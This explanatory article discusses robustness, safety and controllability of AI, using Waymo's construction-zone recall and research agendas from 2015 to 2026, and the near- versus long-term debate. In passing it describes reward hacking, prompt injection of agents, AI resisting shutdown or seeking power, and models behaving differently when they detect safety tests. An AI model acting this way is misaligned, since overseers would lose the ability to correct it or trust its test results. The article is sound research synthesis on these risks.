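# Robustness, safety and controllability as near-term problems in AI research, and how they differ from long-term concerns

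## What do robustness, safety and controllability mean for an AI system in use?

Robustness, safety and controllability are properties of an artificial intelligence (AI) system in use. Robustness is how well the system keeps working when its inputs or surroundings differ from those its makers built and tested it for, whether by chance or through an attack. Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm when people use the system in its real setting. Controllability is the ability of authorised people to stop, override, redirect or limit the system while it runs. Since about 2015, many researchers have treated these as engineering problems to work on now, in systems that already drive cars and write software, and have distinguished them from concerns about far more capable AI that nobody has built yet.

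Engineers need to distinguish robustness, safety and controllability, which people use interchangeably in everyday speech, because a system can have one of these properties and lack the others, and because problems with each need different fixes.

### Trained models and how they fail

Most AI systems in use today rely on a trained model, a computer program that turns an input, such as a camera image, into an output, such as the label "traffic cone". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes training as a process that uses examples to repeatedly adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Programmers do not write the model's rules by hand. The trained model usually does well on inputs that resemble the training examples. For other inputs, its makers depend heavily on tests, because a person cannot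 simply read the model's rules from its weights.

Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, contrasts AI systems with older automation like lifts and washing machines, whose fixed logic gives predictable results. Xu writes that an AI system performs well within the scope of its training data but may perform poorly on data with different statistics. Distribution shift is the term for this difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. A model trained on photographs of upright orange cones in daylight may miss a cone lying on its side in the rain.

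Distribution shift can happen without anyone intending it, but an adversarial input is one that somebody has altered on purpose to make a model fail, for instance by putting stickers on a stop sign so that a vision model mistakes it for a speed limit sign. Inputs rarely hit a model's weakest point by chance, but an attacker searches for it, so a low average error rate offers little protection.

Some models learn from examples and also through reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. Developers commonly use it to refine large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to generate, translate or summarise language. The reward only approximates what developers want, so a model can score highly without doing what they intended.

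An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by taking actions itself, such as running code or using websites, whereas a language model that only answers questions leaves any action to its user. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC define the term more broadly, as any automated entity that senses and responds to its environment and acts to achieve its goals (ISO/IEC, 2022), which includes driverless cars. Agents that read web pages and emails are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in that material and the agent follows them as if they came from its user.

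Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its makers and users intend. It matters for a customer-service chatbot, and many researchers think it would matter far more for a superintelligence, an AI much better than people at practically all cognitive work. Some of them regard a misaligned superintelligence as an existential risk, meaning that it could cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's prospects.

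### A closed construction lane

Suppose a driverless car on a freeway drives into a lane that a road crew has closed with cones. This can have quite different causes.

The car may have misread the cones, perhaps because the crew set them in an unusual pattern or low sun washed out the camera image. The software has a good rule about staying out of closed lanes, but nothing triggered it. This is a failure of robustness, and the fix is better sensors or training data that include more unusual roadworks.

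Or the car may have detected every cone correctly but followed a badly chosen rule. Its software might rank keeping clear of a slow lorry above staying out of a closed lane, so that when a lorry drifts towards it, the car moves over into the path of the road crew. Every component worked as its designers intended, but the result is still a safety failure, and sharper cameras would not prevent it. Engineers use verification to check whether a system meets its specification, and validation to check whether the specification and the system built to it do what people need. This car would pass verification but fail validation.

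Controllability matters once the car is behaving badly, whatever the reason, because someone has to stop it before it reaches the workers. Nobody can stop it in time if the remote operator has not noticed, the connection has dropped, or the car does not respond to a police officer's signal.

Real incidents do not always fit one category. Waymo, a company that runs driverless taxis, recalled 3,871 vehicles in 2026 after some drove into freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator, describes seven cars that drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. Waymo said the software gave the wrong priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. In the terms used here, the cause was a badly chosen rule, a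 robustness failure, or both, by the company's account. Its remedy addressed both possibilities, with better recognition of construction zones and a higher priority for them. It also lowered the car's speed when it detects that it may be in a construction zone, and gave remote staff more scope to assist a car that has entered one. More cars drove into a closure that autumn, and California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways in November, as CBS News reported in *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

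Controllability depends largely on whether people can intervene in time. According to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, the state requires companies to respond to calls from police, firefighters and other emergency officials within 30 seconds. It also lets those officials tell a company to have its cars leave or avoid a marked area within two minutes. At 65 miles an hour, a car covers more than half a mile in 30 seconds and more than two miles in two minutes. These limits are adequate when a fire blocks a street for an hour, but they do little to protect a road worker 200 yards ahead. People at the scene then have to use cruder methods. On 6 November 2026, as Police1 reported in *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*, highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic to clear debris had to steer their own vehicles into a driverless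 car's path to keep it behind them.

Control also depends on two conditions set out in ISO/IEC's technical specification *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024): the system can show its state to a controller, and it can accept and carry out the controller's instructions. A car that mistakes the closed lane for open road may show its remote operator nothing unusual, so the operator has no reason to step in. A robustness failure can therefore disable control before anyone tries to use it. A dropped connection breaks the second condition, and ISO/IEC lists interrupted communication among the causes of an "out of control state", an unsafe state in which the system cannot receive or execute feasible instructions.

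### Why one property does not bring the others

A robust system can be unsafe. If the car with the bad rule about lorries had flawless vision in fog, glare and darkness, it would enter the closed lane in all weathers. Robustness would make the dangerous behaviour more consistent, and the fault might be harder to spot because the car would do well on every test of perception.

A controllable system can also be unreliable. Bengio and colleagues define reliability as consistently performing the intended function under the conditions a system was designed for. A car that stops the instant a remote operator presses a button is highly controllable, even if it misjudges a junction every few miles in ordinary dry weather. Its safety depends on how reliably the operator notices each mistake and reacts to it over many hours.

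A system can also operate safely for years without being controllable. A car that drives flawlessly but ignores every outside command might not hurt anyone in that time. The lack of control would become apparent only when something went wrong or the fire brigade needed the road clear.

Improving one of these properties does not always help the others. If the police can halt a car through a control channel, a thief might try to use the same channel. Adding a way to control a system therefore creates a new need for robustness against false commands.

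### How the definitions differ

Authors define these words differently, and the choice of definition can change how a particular machine is judged. Suppose a car often fails to interpret unusual traffic cones but pulls safely off the road whenever it is uncertain. It is not very robust on the definitions given above, because it stops doing its job when conditions change, though it may well be safe. Bengio and colleagues define robustness as "behaving safely in a wide range of circumstances", including under deliberate attempts to make a system act harmfully. The same car is robust by that standard. This definition, which merges robustness with safety, suits a chatbot reasonably well, because the main concern is often whether a clever user can get it to give dangerous help. It is less useful after an accident, when investigators need to know whether the system failed to cope with its surroundings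 or coped well and did the wrong thing. It is worth keeping the properties separate, as ISO/IEC do in listing robustness, reliability, safety and security.

"Control" is even more confusing. Some researchers use it for the activity of people monitoring a system after it has been built and intervening where needed, often in a feedback loop, so that it behaves as they want. ISO/IEC define the verb similarly, in an engineering sense, as comparing actual output with expected output and correcting the difference.

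Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, define controllability as a property of the system itself. A controllable system remains "reliably interruptible, overridable, redirectable, and constrainable" by explicit signals while it runs, and keeps its ordinary usefulness when no such signal is present. The last clause rules out a cheap solution, since a car that never leaves the garage gives no operator any trouble. They break the property into five requirements, which are easy to picture on the road:

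- **Authority:** an official order to stop outranks the passenger's destination.
- **Interruptibility:** the car actually halts, and does so in time, instead of merely acknowledging the order.
- **Runtime enforceability:** the limit binds the car on the road, where training alone would only have encouraged it to comply.
- **Persistence:** the order still holds ten minutes later, after the software has planned a new route.
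- **Auditability:** a log lets investigators see what happened and on whose instruction.

The two usages can lead to opposite conclusions about the same company. A firm whose staff watch screens is practising control, but if its cars respond late or unpredictably to the staff's signals, the cars have little controllability. Another firm's cars might respond perfectly to every signal while nobody is watching them. Both are needed, so it is better not to use one word for the two. From here on, "controllability" has the sense that Li and colleagues give it, with the added condition that the signals come from authorised people, whereas ISO/IEC allow the controller to be another machine. "Interruptibility" means the part of controllability that concerns stopping or pausing a system safely, without the system avoiding or undoing the interruption.

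Li and colleagues also separate controllability from alignment. Alignment shapes what a system does by default, while controllability matters when the default is wrong or disputed. They consider the objection that the distinction is temporary because better-aligned models will eventually learn to defer to oversight. They reply that people need a way to halt a system precisely when its alignment is imperfect or uncertain. That seems right, but it depends on how the halt works. If a stop order reaches a language-model agent only as more text, compliance still depends on how developers trained the model, so controllability depends on alignment. A mechanism outside the model, such as one that cuts off its access to tools, avoids this dependence.

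### The dispute over what matters most

Researchers use the phrase "loss of control" for a wide range of events. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for AI systems that come to operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The car in the construction lane arguably fits the first description for half a minute, but not the second, because someone can eventually block it or tow it away. According to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), older writing on AI safety treated loss of control mainly as a threshold that a sufficiently capable system either crosses or does not, with human survival at stake.

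Some researchers hold that the urgent problems are those like the one in the construction lane, which has many equivalents in hospitals, offices and computer networks. These AI systems are already running, their failures can be studied, and people are exposed to them today. Others think the gravest problem is a future AI so capable that a failure of control could not be reversed, leaving no chance to learn from the first accident. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) ties control to people's ability to set goals and achieve them, and argues that individuals and groups can lose some of that ability even to AI far below superintelligence. The experts who contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* agree that current ways of managing risk are improving but insufficient. They differ on how quickly capabilities will grow and how severe the risks may become.

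## How did these come to be treated as near-term engineering problems?

Researchers had described several of these problems, and proposed remedies for some, well before anyone argued over which deserved priority. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) describes two hypothetical machines that carry out their instructions but do damage the instructions did not mention. A software agent told to bring a disk below 90 per cent full deletes irreplaceable files that nobody has copied to tape. A road-repair robot fills a pothole but leaves its steamroller and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway.

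Their remedy was a standing order called "dont-disturb". The user states a condition, for instance that every file still exists or has a copy on tape, and the agent may not take any action that makes the condition false. Before adding a delete command to its plan, the agent checks whether the command would violate the condition. If it would, the agent can copy the file to tape first or look for another plan, and if no safe plan exists, it should refuse the order. A weaker constraint, "restore", requires the agent to tidy up after itself unless doing so conflicts with a direct order.

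The method assumes that the agent has complete and correct information about its surroundings, that nothing else changes them, and that every action has a predictable result. Weld and Etzioni stated these assumptions and offered the method as an illustration. In the paper, subtitled "a call to arms", they mainly argued that society would reject autonomous agents unless there was a credible way to make them safe.

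Etzioni later sat on a panel of leading researchers that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) asked in 2008 to consider their field's effects on society. Horvitz and Selman chaired it and described its purpose in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009). The 25 members, listed in AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures*, split into three groups, which covered near-term opportunities and concerns, more speculative long-term outcomes, and legal and ethical challenges (Horvitz, 2014, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*). Researchers were therefore already separating near-term from long-term questions several years before the agendas that made the distinction familiar.

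In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years after the panel, Selman recalled its general view that developments needed careful study but no immediate action, and that warnings from outside the field seemed alarmist. By the time of the slides, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds. Selman attributed this mainly to machine perception finally starting to work. That progress also matters for treating safety as an engineering problem, because a program that can see well enough to steer a car can also make mistakes that hurt people.

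### The research priorities of 2015

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) set the pattern for later agendas. It came out of a 2015 conference on the future of AI, drew on input from attendees, and became the basis of an open letter with more than 8,000 signatures. Stuart Russell co-wrote the standard AI textbook, Daniel Dewey studied machine superintelligence at Oxford, and Max Tegmark is a physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute, which funds research on making AI beneficial.

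They divided their priorities into a short-term half and a long-term half. The short-term half begins with economics, such as forecasting which jobs machines will take over, and with law and ethics, such as who is liable when a driverless car crashes. It then turns to computer science for "robust" AI, by which the authors meant AI that reliably does what people want. That is a much broader use of the word than the one in this account. They identified four properties, corresponding to different ways in which a system can fail:

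- **Verification:** "Did I build the system right?" Engineers try to prove that the system has certain formal properties.
- **Validity:** "Did I build the right system?" This is the concern of validation, which the car with the bad rule about lorries would fail.
- **Security:** How can its makers stop unauthorised people from manipulating it?
- **Control:** "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?" This concerns people's ability to keep meaningful control once the system is running.

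Russell and colleagues had some grounds for optimism about verification. Programmers had already built seL4, the core of an operating system, and checked mathematically that it meets its specification. But robots are harder to verify than ordinary software because their correctness depends on a world their designers know only in part, not just on a machine they understand completely. Learning makes verification harder still. Statistical theory can limit the probability of large errors, but mostly under unrealistic conditions, and even then a meaningful guarantee requires prohibitively large samples.

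Their examples of control were equally practical. They wanted research on how an automated vehicle should hand control to a human driver, and on which decisions in a team of people and machines most need human judgement.

### What a proof of safety covers

According to Russell and colleagues, a verification theorem generally states that if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. Such a proof can fail to protect people if the environment violates φ or if ψ omits something needed for safety.

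In the driverless car example, φ could be the assumption that road crews mark every closed lane with upright cones, and ψ the requirement that the car never enters a closed lane. Suppose engineers prove that the car satisfies ψ whenever φ holds. One night a crew closes a lane with a parked truck and no cones, and the car drives in. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply to this road because φ doesn't hold there. Many failures under distribution shift have this structure, with φ as an assumption about the data that developers never wrote down.

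A verified system can also fail because the requirement ψ is wrong. Russell and colleagues gave the example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose task is to clean up as much dirt as possible. Because it can empty its own dirt container, it repeatedly dumps dirt on the floor and cleans it up again, adding to its total each time. Its sensors and motors work perfectly, and a proof that it maximises the amount of dirt collected could be correct. The requirement should have been about how clean the floor is. Even that needs careful wording, since a robot could keep a floor clean by locking the family out of the room.

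The two kinds of failure can be hard to separate. For example, the car might be required never to stop on a freeway, on the assumption that nobody walks there. If a road worker steps into the lane, the car can satisfy the requirement and hit the worker. The requirement would have done no harm had the assumption held, so engineers could reasonably fix either the requirement or the assumption.

Further proof cannot close this gap completely. To verify the requirements ψ themselves, engineers would need a formal definition of "beneficial" or "desirable", which they do not have. A proof can rule out many programming errors, but people still have to judge whether the assumptions are realistic and the requirements are the right ones. Russell and colleagues noted that software engineers commonly find correct specifications can be harder to write than correct code.

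Newer proposals use the same structure. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes a family of approaches that combine a mathematical model of how the AI system affects the world, a mathematical specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier. The world model corresponds to φ and the specification to ψ. Writing φ as an explicit model lets people inspect and improve it, but the guarantee still depends on the model being accurate enough.

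### The same headings for more capable systems

The long-term half of the 2015 agenda concerns systems that could learn as broadly as humans and outperform them at most cognitive tasks. Russell and colleagues justified modest spending on this research by comparing it to home insurance. Like the short-term half, it has headings for verification, validity, security and control, but it has none for economics or law.

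Much of the verification work carries over unchanged, since bug-free hardware and software would be valuable in any system. The new difficulty is verifying a system that modifies itself, possibly many times in succession. Its designers would want proof that each new version is as trustworthy as the last. But Gödel's incompleteness theorems imply that a sufficiently powerful, consistent formal system cannot prove in the obvious way that another system like itself is reliable. Russell and colleagues did not know whether researchers could overcome this.

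For validity, the stakes rise and the requirements become harder to write. Listing the rules may be feasible for a vacuum cleaner, but not for an agent that acts across many areas of life. Russell and colleagues gave the example of encoding an entire body of law, since law works in practice only because people interpret it flexibly. They also expected very capable agents to try to manipulate their own reward signals. As one alternative, they suggested inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what people want from what they do.

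In the short-term half, security means keeping intruders out of the system, while in the long-term half it may also require building a "container" to confine an AI whose behaviour defenders do not trust.

Control changes most between the near term and the long term. A driver who takes over from a self-driving car does not expect it to resist. But Russell and colleagues pointed out that a very capable system pursuing a task would have a reason to avoid being switched off or repurposed, since either would prevent it from finishing. They called for research on "corrigible" systems, which lack this tendency, and on why systems might acquire resources that their task does not obviously require.

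The agenda that did most to establish the near-term framing used the same four headings for near-term and long-term work, rather than presenting them as separate fields. Much of the research was the same for both, especially in verification.

### The cleaning robot

In *Transcript*, a Future of Life Institute interview, Conn (2016) reported watching all four White House symposia on AI that summer and noticing that researchers often insisted that talks cover only short-term issues.

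Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published a list that suited this mood. The group came from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They supported work on privacy, fairness and security but limited their own list to accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. To illustrate their five problems they invented a robot that cleans an office:

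- **Negative side effects:** The robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- **Reward hacking:** The robot earns a reward when it sees no mess, so it switches off its own vision.
- **Scalable oversight:** The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but people have time to check only a few of its decisions.
- **Safe exploration:** The robot should try out different ways of mopping, but never by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
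- **Distributional shift:** The robot learned to clean factory floors with harsh chemicals, and then uses them in an office.

Amodei and colleagues sorted these problems by where the design went wrong. Side effects and reward hacking arise when designers give the system the wrong objective. The vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt is an example of reward hacking. Scalable oversight is needed when designers have a good way of judging behaviour but cannot use it often. Unsafe exploration and distributional shift can cause harm even when the objective is right, because of how the system learns.

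Their discussion of side effects shows why a seemingly trivial problem is difficult. Designers could penalise the robot for breaking the vase, but an office contains countless other things it might damage. They might instead penalise change in general. If *s*₀ is the state of the office at the start and *sᵢ* is its state now, the penalty could be the distance between them, *d*(*sᵢ*, *s*₀). But a robot with this penalty would also try to stop the staff from moving their own chairs. A better version compares the current state of the office with the state it would be in if the robot had done nothing. Doing nothing can also cause harm, though, for instance when the robot is carrying a heavy box. The penalty also depends on how designers measure distance, since a spinning fan could count as either constant or constantly changing. Weld and Etzioni had avoided some of these problems by having users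 name the conditions that mattered, but more than two decades later nobody had a reliable way to protect everything users forgot to name.

Amodei and colleagues also described distributional shift precisely. A model is trained on data from one distribution, *p*₀, and used on data from another, *p*\*. They wanted a model that often does well on *p*\* and can detect when it is doing badly, so that it can act cautiously or ask a person. One established technique assumes that the mix of inputs *x* changes while the relation between an input and its correct answer *y* stays the same, or *p*₀(*y*|*x*) = *p*\*(*y*|*x*). Developers can then weight each training example by *p*\*(*x*)/*p*₀(*x*), so that inputs more common in use than in training count for more. If a kind of input makes up 0.1 per cent of the training data and 10 per cent of the data in use, each example of it counts 100 times. A few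 unusual examples can then dominate the result. Amodei and colleagues had the more basic worry that developers cannot test the assumption, so the system might fail without anyone noticing.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) used everyday examples, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase in an office. Public discussion of accidents had concentrated on extreme scenarios such as a superintelligence with a badly chosen objective. The paper argued that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents", and that doing so could lead to speculation that lacked precision. It distinguished its approach from that of a "futurist community", including the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which it said had not focused much on modern machine learning. It still presented its own work as likely to be useful against both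 short-term and long-term risks.

Google's announcement, *Bringing Precision to AI Safety* (2016), described the five problems as long-term research questions that were minor issues at the time but important for future systems. They were near-term in the sense that researchers could start experiments on them immediately.

### DeepMind's three areas

Some of those experiments soon appeared in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small simulated worlds, built by the AI company DeepMind, in which an agent moves around a grid. It includes tests of side effects, reward gaming, distributional shift and safe exploration. The agent learns from a visible reward, while the researchers keep a hidden score that measures what they actually want. A world tests specification if the reward and the score differ, and robustness if they are the same.

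After some tuning, two standard learning algorithms earned the visible reward quite well but failed the specification tests. The researchers had expected this, since neither algorithm had any mechanism for dealing with a flawed reward. The result is therefore little evidence of how often such failures would occur in practice, but the tests gave other researchers a repeatable way to compare solutions.

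In September 2018 Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini opened DeepMind's safety research blog by dividing the field into specification, robustness and assurance (Vika 2018, *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*). Specification means defining what the system is for, so that its behaviour matches what its operators intend. Robustness means that the system stays within safe limits when conditions change or somebody attacks it. Assurance means that people can monitor and control the system while it operates.

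Most of the problems on the earlier lists fit into these areas. The vase and the disabled camera are specification problems, and the factory chemicals are a robustness problem. Assurance includes the 2015 question of whether people can fix a system they have built wrong, which Amodei and colleagues had mentioned only in passing. DeepMind's categories classify faults by type, regardless of when they might occur. The team worked on both near-term and long-term risks, according to Analytics India Magazine.

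DeepMind's researchers also argued that safety is part of ordinary engineering. According to the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Pushmeet Kohli, who led a research team at DeepMind, saw making AI robust and reliable as part of building it, just as keeping a bridge standing is part of designing one. The comparison is a good argument against leaving safety to a separate department. It describes the state of the art less well, because bridge engineers can calculate the load a design will bear, and designers of learning systems had nothing comparable.

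### Unsolved problems and an unstated motive

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) revised the lists of 2015 and 2016 for a machine learning (ML) field that had moved on to large language models, and named four areas. John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt worked on both this paper and *Concrete Problems*.

They included both attacks and rare, extreme events under robustness. They noted that even a stop sign can be difficult, since a self-driving car should ignore one printed on a shirt or held upside down by a traffic officer. Their second area, monitoring, covers ways to detect unusual inputs, hidden flaws and unexpected abilities. It also includes calibration, which helps an operator judge how far to trust a model. When a well-calibrated model gives a 70 per cent chance of rain, it rains about 70 per cent of the time.

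Alignment, in their agenda, concerns objectives that are hard to specify and easy to exploit. They cited an agent in a boat-racing game that earned a high score by going the wrong way, catching fire and hitting other boats, without finishing the race. The last area, systemic safety, concerns the setting in which people use AI, including computer security and how well governments and military commanders make decisions. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) contrasts this wider scope with the accidents that Amodei and colleagues listed.

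The areas overlap in ways that were less clear in the earlier lists. If developers train one model to score another's behaviour and use the scores as rewards, the second model can earn rewards by finding inputs on which the scorer is wrong, much as an attacker searches for a picture that fools a vision system. Better defences against adversarial inputs would therefore also help against reward hacking. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that safety requires progress in all four areas, with each providing protection where another fails.

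They gave several reasons to start early. A military report had estimated that engineers make about 75 per cent of the decisions most critical to a system's safety early in development. They also pointed to commercial pressure, citing Boeing's 737 MAX, whose two crashes killed 346 people. These are familiar engineering arguments that don't depend on any view about superintelligence.

Hendrycks and a co-author described a further motive in a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where people often discuss existential risk. They explained that the 2021 paper was for an academic audience, much of which "would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk". The post presents many of the same research areas, this time with that risk as the reason for working on them.

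For example, the 2021 paper presents honesty as a way to give human monitors an accurate impression of what a model has and has not understood. The post also mentions that honesty could expose a model that deceives people about its plans until they can no longer stop it. The paper briefly mentions power-seeking as an unintended goal that researchers might try to detect, while preventing it is the first topic in the post.

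The episode shows that the near-term framing was chosen partly with the audience in mind, so a list of practical problems is poor evidence that its authors consider long-term risk unimportant. It does not show that the engineering arguments were insincere, and the stop-sign problem is real whatever the reason for studying it. The paper was also open about its wider interests. It defined its field as having an "emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks" and discussed deceptive models and nuclear close calls.

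### From Singapore in 2025 to agents in 2026

By 2025, research agendas once written by small groups of authors were being drawn up at international meetings. More than 100 participants from 11 countries met in Singapore on 26 April and contributed to the *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a synthesis of priorities for technical safety research. They included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, officials from several governments' AI safety institutes, and academics from China, the United States and elsewhere. Russell and Tegmark sat on the planning committee, and Hendrycks and Steinhardt were among the contributors.

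The 2015 document clearly influenced the Singapore glossary, which defines verification and validation with almost the same questions, about building the system right and building the right system. DeepMind had used "assurance" to mean monitoring and controlling a running system, but in Singapore it meant the whole process of finding out whether a system performs as intended.

The 2025 document has three areas:

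- **Risk assessment** measures how likely and how severe a harm could be.
- **Development** covers specifying, designing and verifying a system.
- **Control** covers monitoring and intervention after people start using it.

More than 100 contributors from 13 countries produced an updated edition after a second meeting in May 2026. They made societal resilience, previously part of control, a fourth area. It covers preparing institutions and infrastructure for failures and misuse, and responding when these happen. They separated it because the growing number of incidents showed that prevention was not enough. They also judged that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. Preventing incidents like those requires stronger incentives to use known techniques, which a list of research problems cannot provide.

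The scope has narrowed in one respect since 2015. Both editions concentrate on general-purpose AI, which can perform a wide range of tasks, and the 2026 edition explicitly excludes self-driving cars as narrow systems. These were a main example in 2015, when Russell and colleagues used them to discuss verification, legal liability and ethics, and recommended them as a test-bed for handing over control. Waymo's construction-zone recall in 2026 shows that the problem remains unsolved. The Singapore list is therefore incomplete as an agenda for systems in use, because it omits one of the clearest cases of software that can injure people directly.

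Attention has shifted towards AI agents that work on computers. A companion report to the 2026 edition sets out ten principles for managing their risks. During design, an agent should be given only the access its task requires (least privilege), its actions should be traceable to an identifiable agent (traceable identity), and records should let others examine what it did (auditability). Before and during release, its makers should test it properly (validated deployment), prepare it for attacks such as prompt injection (adversarial resilience), and make sure that groups of agents do not go wrong together (multi-agent stability). Once the agent is at work, checks should continue (runtime assurance), and people should be able to stop it (interruptibility), understand its behaviour (legibility) and supervise it (human oversight).

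These principles resemble ordinary good practice in computer security and operations, and mature tools already exist for some of them. Practices for groups of agents are much less developed. The companion report leaves out agents that pursue misaligned goals, so an organisation could follow its advice closely without addressing the risk of an agent that works against its operators.

The main report, by contrast, describes behaviour that undermines human control as a major practical challenge for safety testing now. Some advanced models can recognise when they are undergoing a safety test and behave differently, which makes the results harder to trust. In 2015, Russell and colleagues had placed systems that might resist human control only in the long-term half of their agenda.

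## What separates a near-term problem from a long-term one?

A problem can move from the long-term list to the near-term one, as AI that resists human control has. Whether that matters depends on what "near-term" and "long-term" mean, and writers have used the terms to mean several things.

### Two labels and two camps

*Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) distinguishes "presentists", who want attention to go to existing and near-term AI, from "futurists", who want it to go to AI that could radically transform the world. Futurist views date from the start of the field, when researchers such as I.J. Good and Marvin Minsky expected machines to think at a human level before long. When those predictions failed, most researchers turned to narrow, single-task systems, and some worried that more ambitious work would damage their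 reputations.

Some futurists wanted to build a general intelligence. Others started from the ethical view that all lives count equally, including future lives, which may far outnumber those of people alive now. People who hold this view look for anything that could change humanity's whole course, and compare AI with nuclear war or global warming. Presentists mostly preferred to work on systems they could test. Baum found it ironic that the principle of equality that leads one person to fight racial bias in criminal sentencing can lead another to set that problem aside, because its effects on the distant future look small.

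Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, divided both people and issues into short-term and longer-term groups. They defined short-term issues as immediate or imminent, like threats to privacy, and longer-term ones as less certain, like AI developing broad superhuman capabilities. They thought it a mistake to see the two as disconnected. But their definition contrasts how soon one kind of issue will arise with how uncertain the other is, and a problem can easily be both imminent and uncertain. For example, a hospital might start using a new chatbot next Monday without anyone knowing how often it will give dangerous advice.

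In *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, written for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in 2017, Brundage defined short-term AI policy by time and long-term policy by capability. The first covered issues society faces today, such as liability for driverless cars, and the second covered issues that arise only, or to a much greater extent, once AI is far more advanced. Brundage called the distinction "not very solid", because advanced AI might arrive sooner than many people expected and its worst economic effects might appear later than its safety risks.

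### Four dimensions

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, compared definitions like these and found four dimensions in them:

- **Capabilities:** Does the work concern current AI or much more advanced AI?
- **Impacts:** Does it concern immediate effects on society or effects much further into the future?
- **Certainty:** Does it concern problems that people understand fairly well or more speculative ones?
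- **Extremity:** Does it concern harms of every size or mainly those that could be very large?

Capabilities, impacts, certainty and extremity are all matters of degree. The first two both involve time, so "near-term" could refer to either. Prunkl and Whittlestone treated certainty and extremity as motives for choosing one subject over another. The AI researcher Andrew Ng, for example, objected on grounds of certainty when he compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, a problem nobody could work on productively because nobody had set foot there. The Open Philanthropy Project, a funder, gave a reason based on extremity when it explained that it was more interested in developments that would affect more people more deeply. Ng and the funder could therefore choose different work even if they agreed on when every development would happen.

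The dimensions are connected because the largest possible harms tend to be those nobody has seen yet. People who care most about extreme harms therefore usually have to accept speculation. Prunkl and Whittlestone suggested that this tension may be a central cause of the split between the two communities.

The "impacts" dimension arguably needs dividing again, into when a harm begins and how long it lasts. For example, the harm from a catastrophe in 2028 would begin soon and might never end. The table places five problems on the four dimensions, with both kinds of timing under impacts. The placements are judgements, and a specialist could dispute several of them.

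| Problem | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A driverless car misreads a road sign | Current AI | Immediate, though an injury can last a lifetime | High: investigators can reconstruct a crash | Low to moderate: a few people in each crash |
| A hiring model marks down applicants from one group | Current AI | Immediate rejections, with effects on whole careers and perhaps beyond | High for the bias, lower for its lasting effects | Moderate: one model can screen applicants for many firms |
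| An attacker hijacks an agent through prompt injection | Current AI | Usually immediate | High for the method, lower for the worst outcome | Anything from a leaked email to a failed power grid |
| People slowly lose skills, or trust in institutions | Current AI | Builds up over years or decades and may be hard to reverse | Low to moderate: AI is one cause among many | Possibly very high |
| A superintelligence resists correction | Far more advanced AI | Begins at an unknown date and could be permanent | Low: nobody has observed such a system | Highest: it could include extinction |

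The road sign is a near-term problem by nearly every criterion, and the superintelligence is a long-term one by all of them, unless it arrives soon. Neither label fits the three problems in between well.

Suppose a hiring model learns from a firm's past appointments and gives women low scores for engineering jobs. The women it rejects gain no experience. The next model learns from newer records, which contain even fewer successful women, and scores women lower still. The University of Cambridge paper *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond 'near-term' and 'long-term'* describes a similar worry on a larger scale, that algorithmic bias, unemployment and the concentration of power in technology companies could together lock in much more extreme global inequality. It is unclear how long such effects would last. Some people use "long-term" to mean a few decades and others many centuries,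 and a biased hiring model is a far more convincing example of a long-term problem in the first sense.

The hijacked agent is an awkward case because its severity depends heavily on where people use it. The same hidden instruction might leak someone's calendar if the agent is a personal assistant, or cut off a town's water if an engineer has connected the agent to the pumps. The second attack doesn't require more advanced AI and could happen just as soon.

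Slow loss of skill or trust fits neither label. It is near-term in capabilities, because it comes from AI that people already use, but it looks long-term on the other dimensions. A hospital whose junior doctors always read scans with AI may find out only years later, during an outage, that few of them can read scans without it. Researchers who look for present harms may miss this problem because there is no incident to investigate, and those who study superintelligence may miss it because no advanced AI is involved. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought the field had neglected problems of this kind, and said most of their own research was on them.

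### Catastrophe by accumulation

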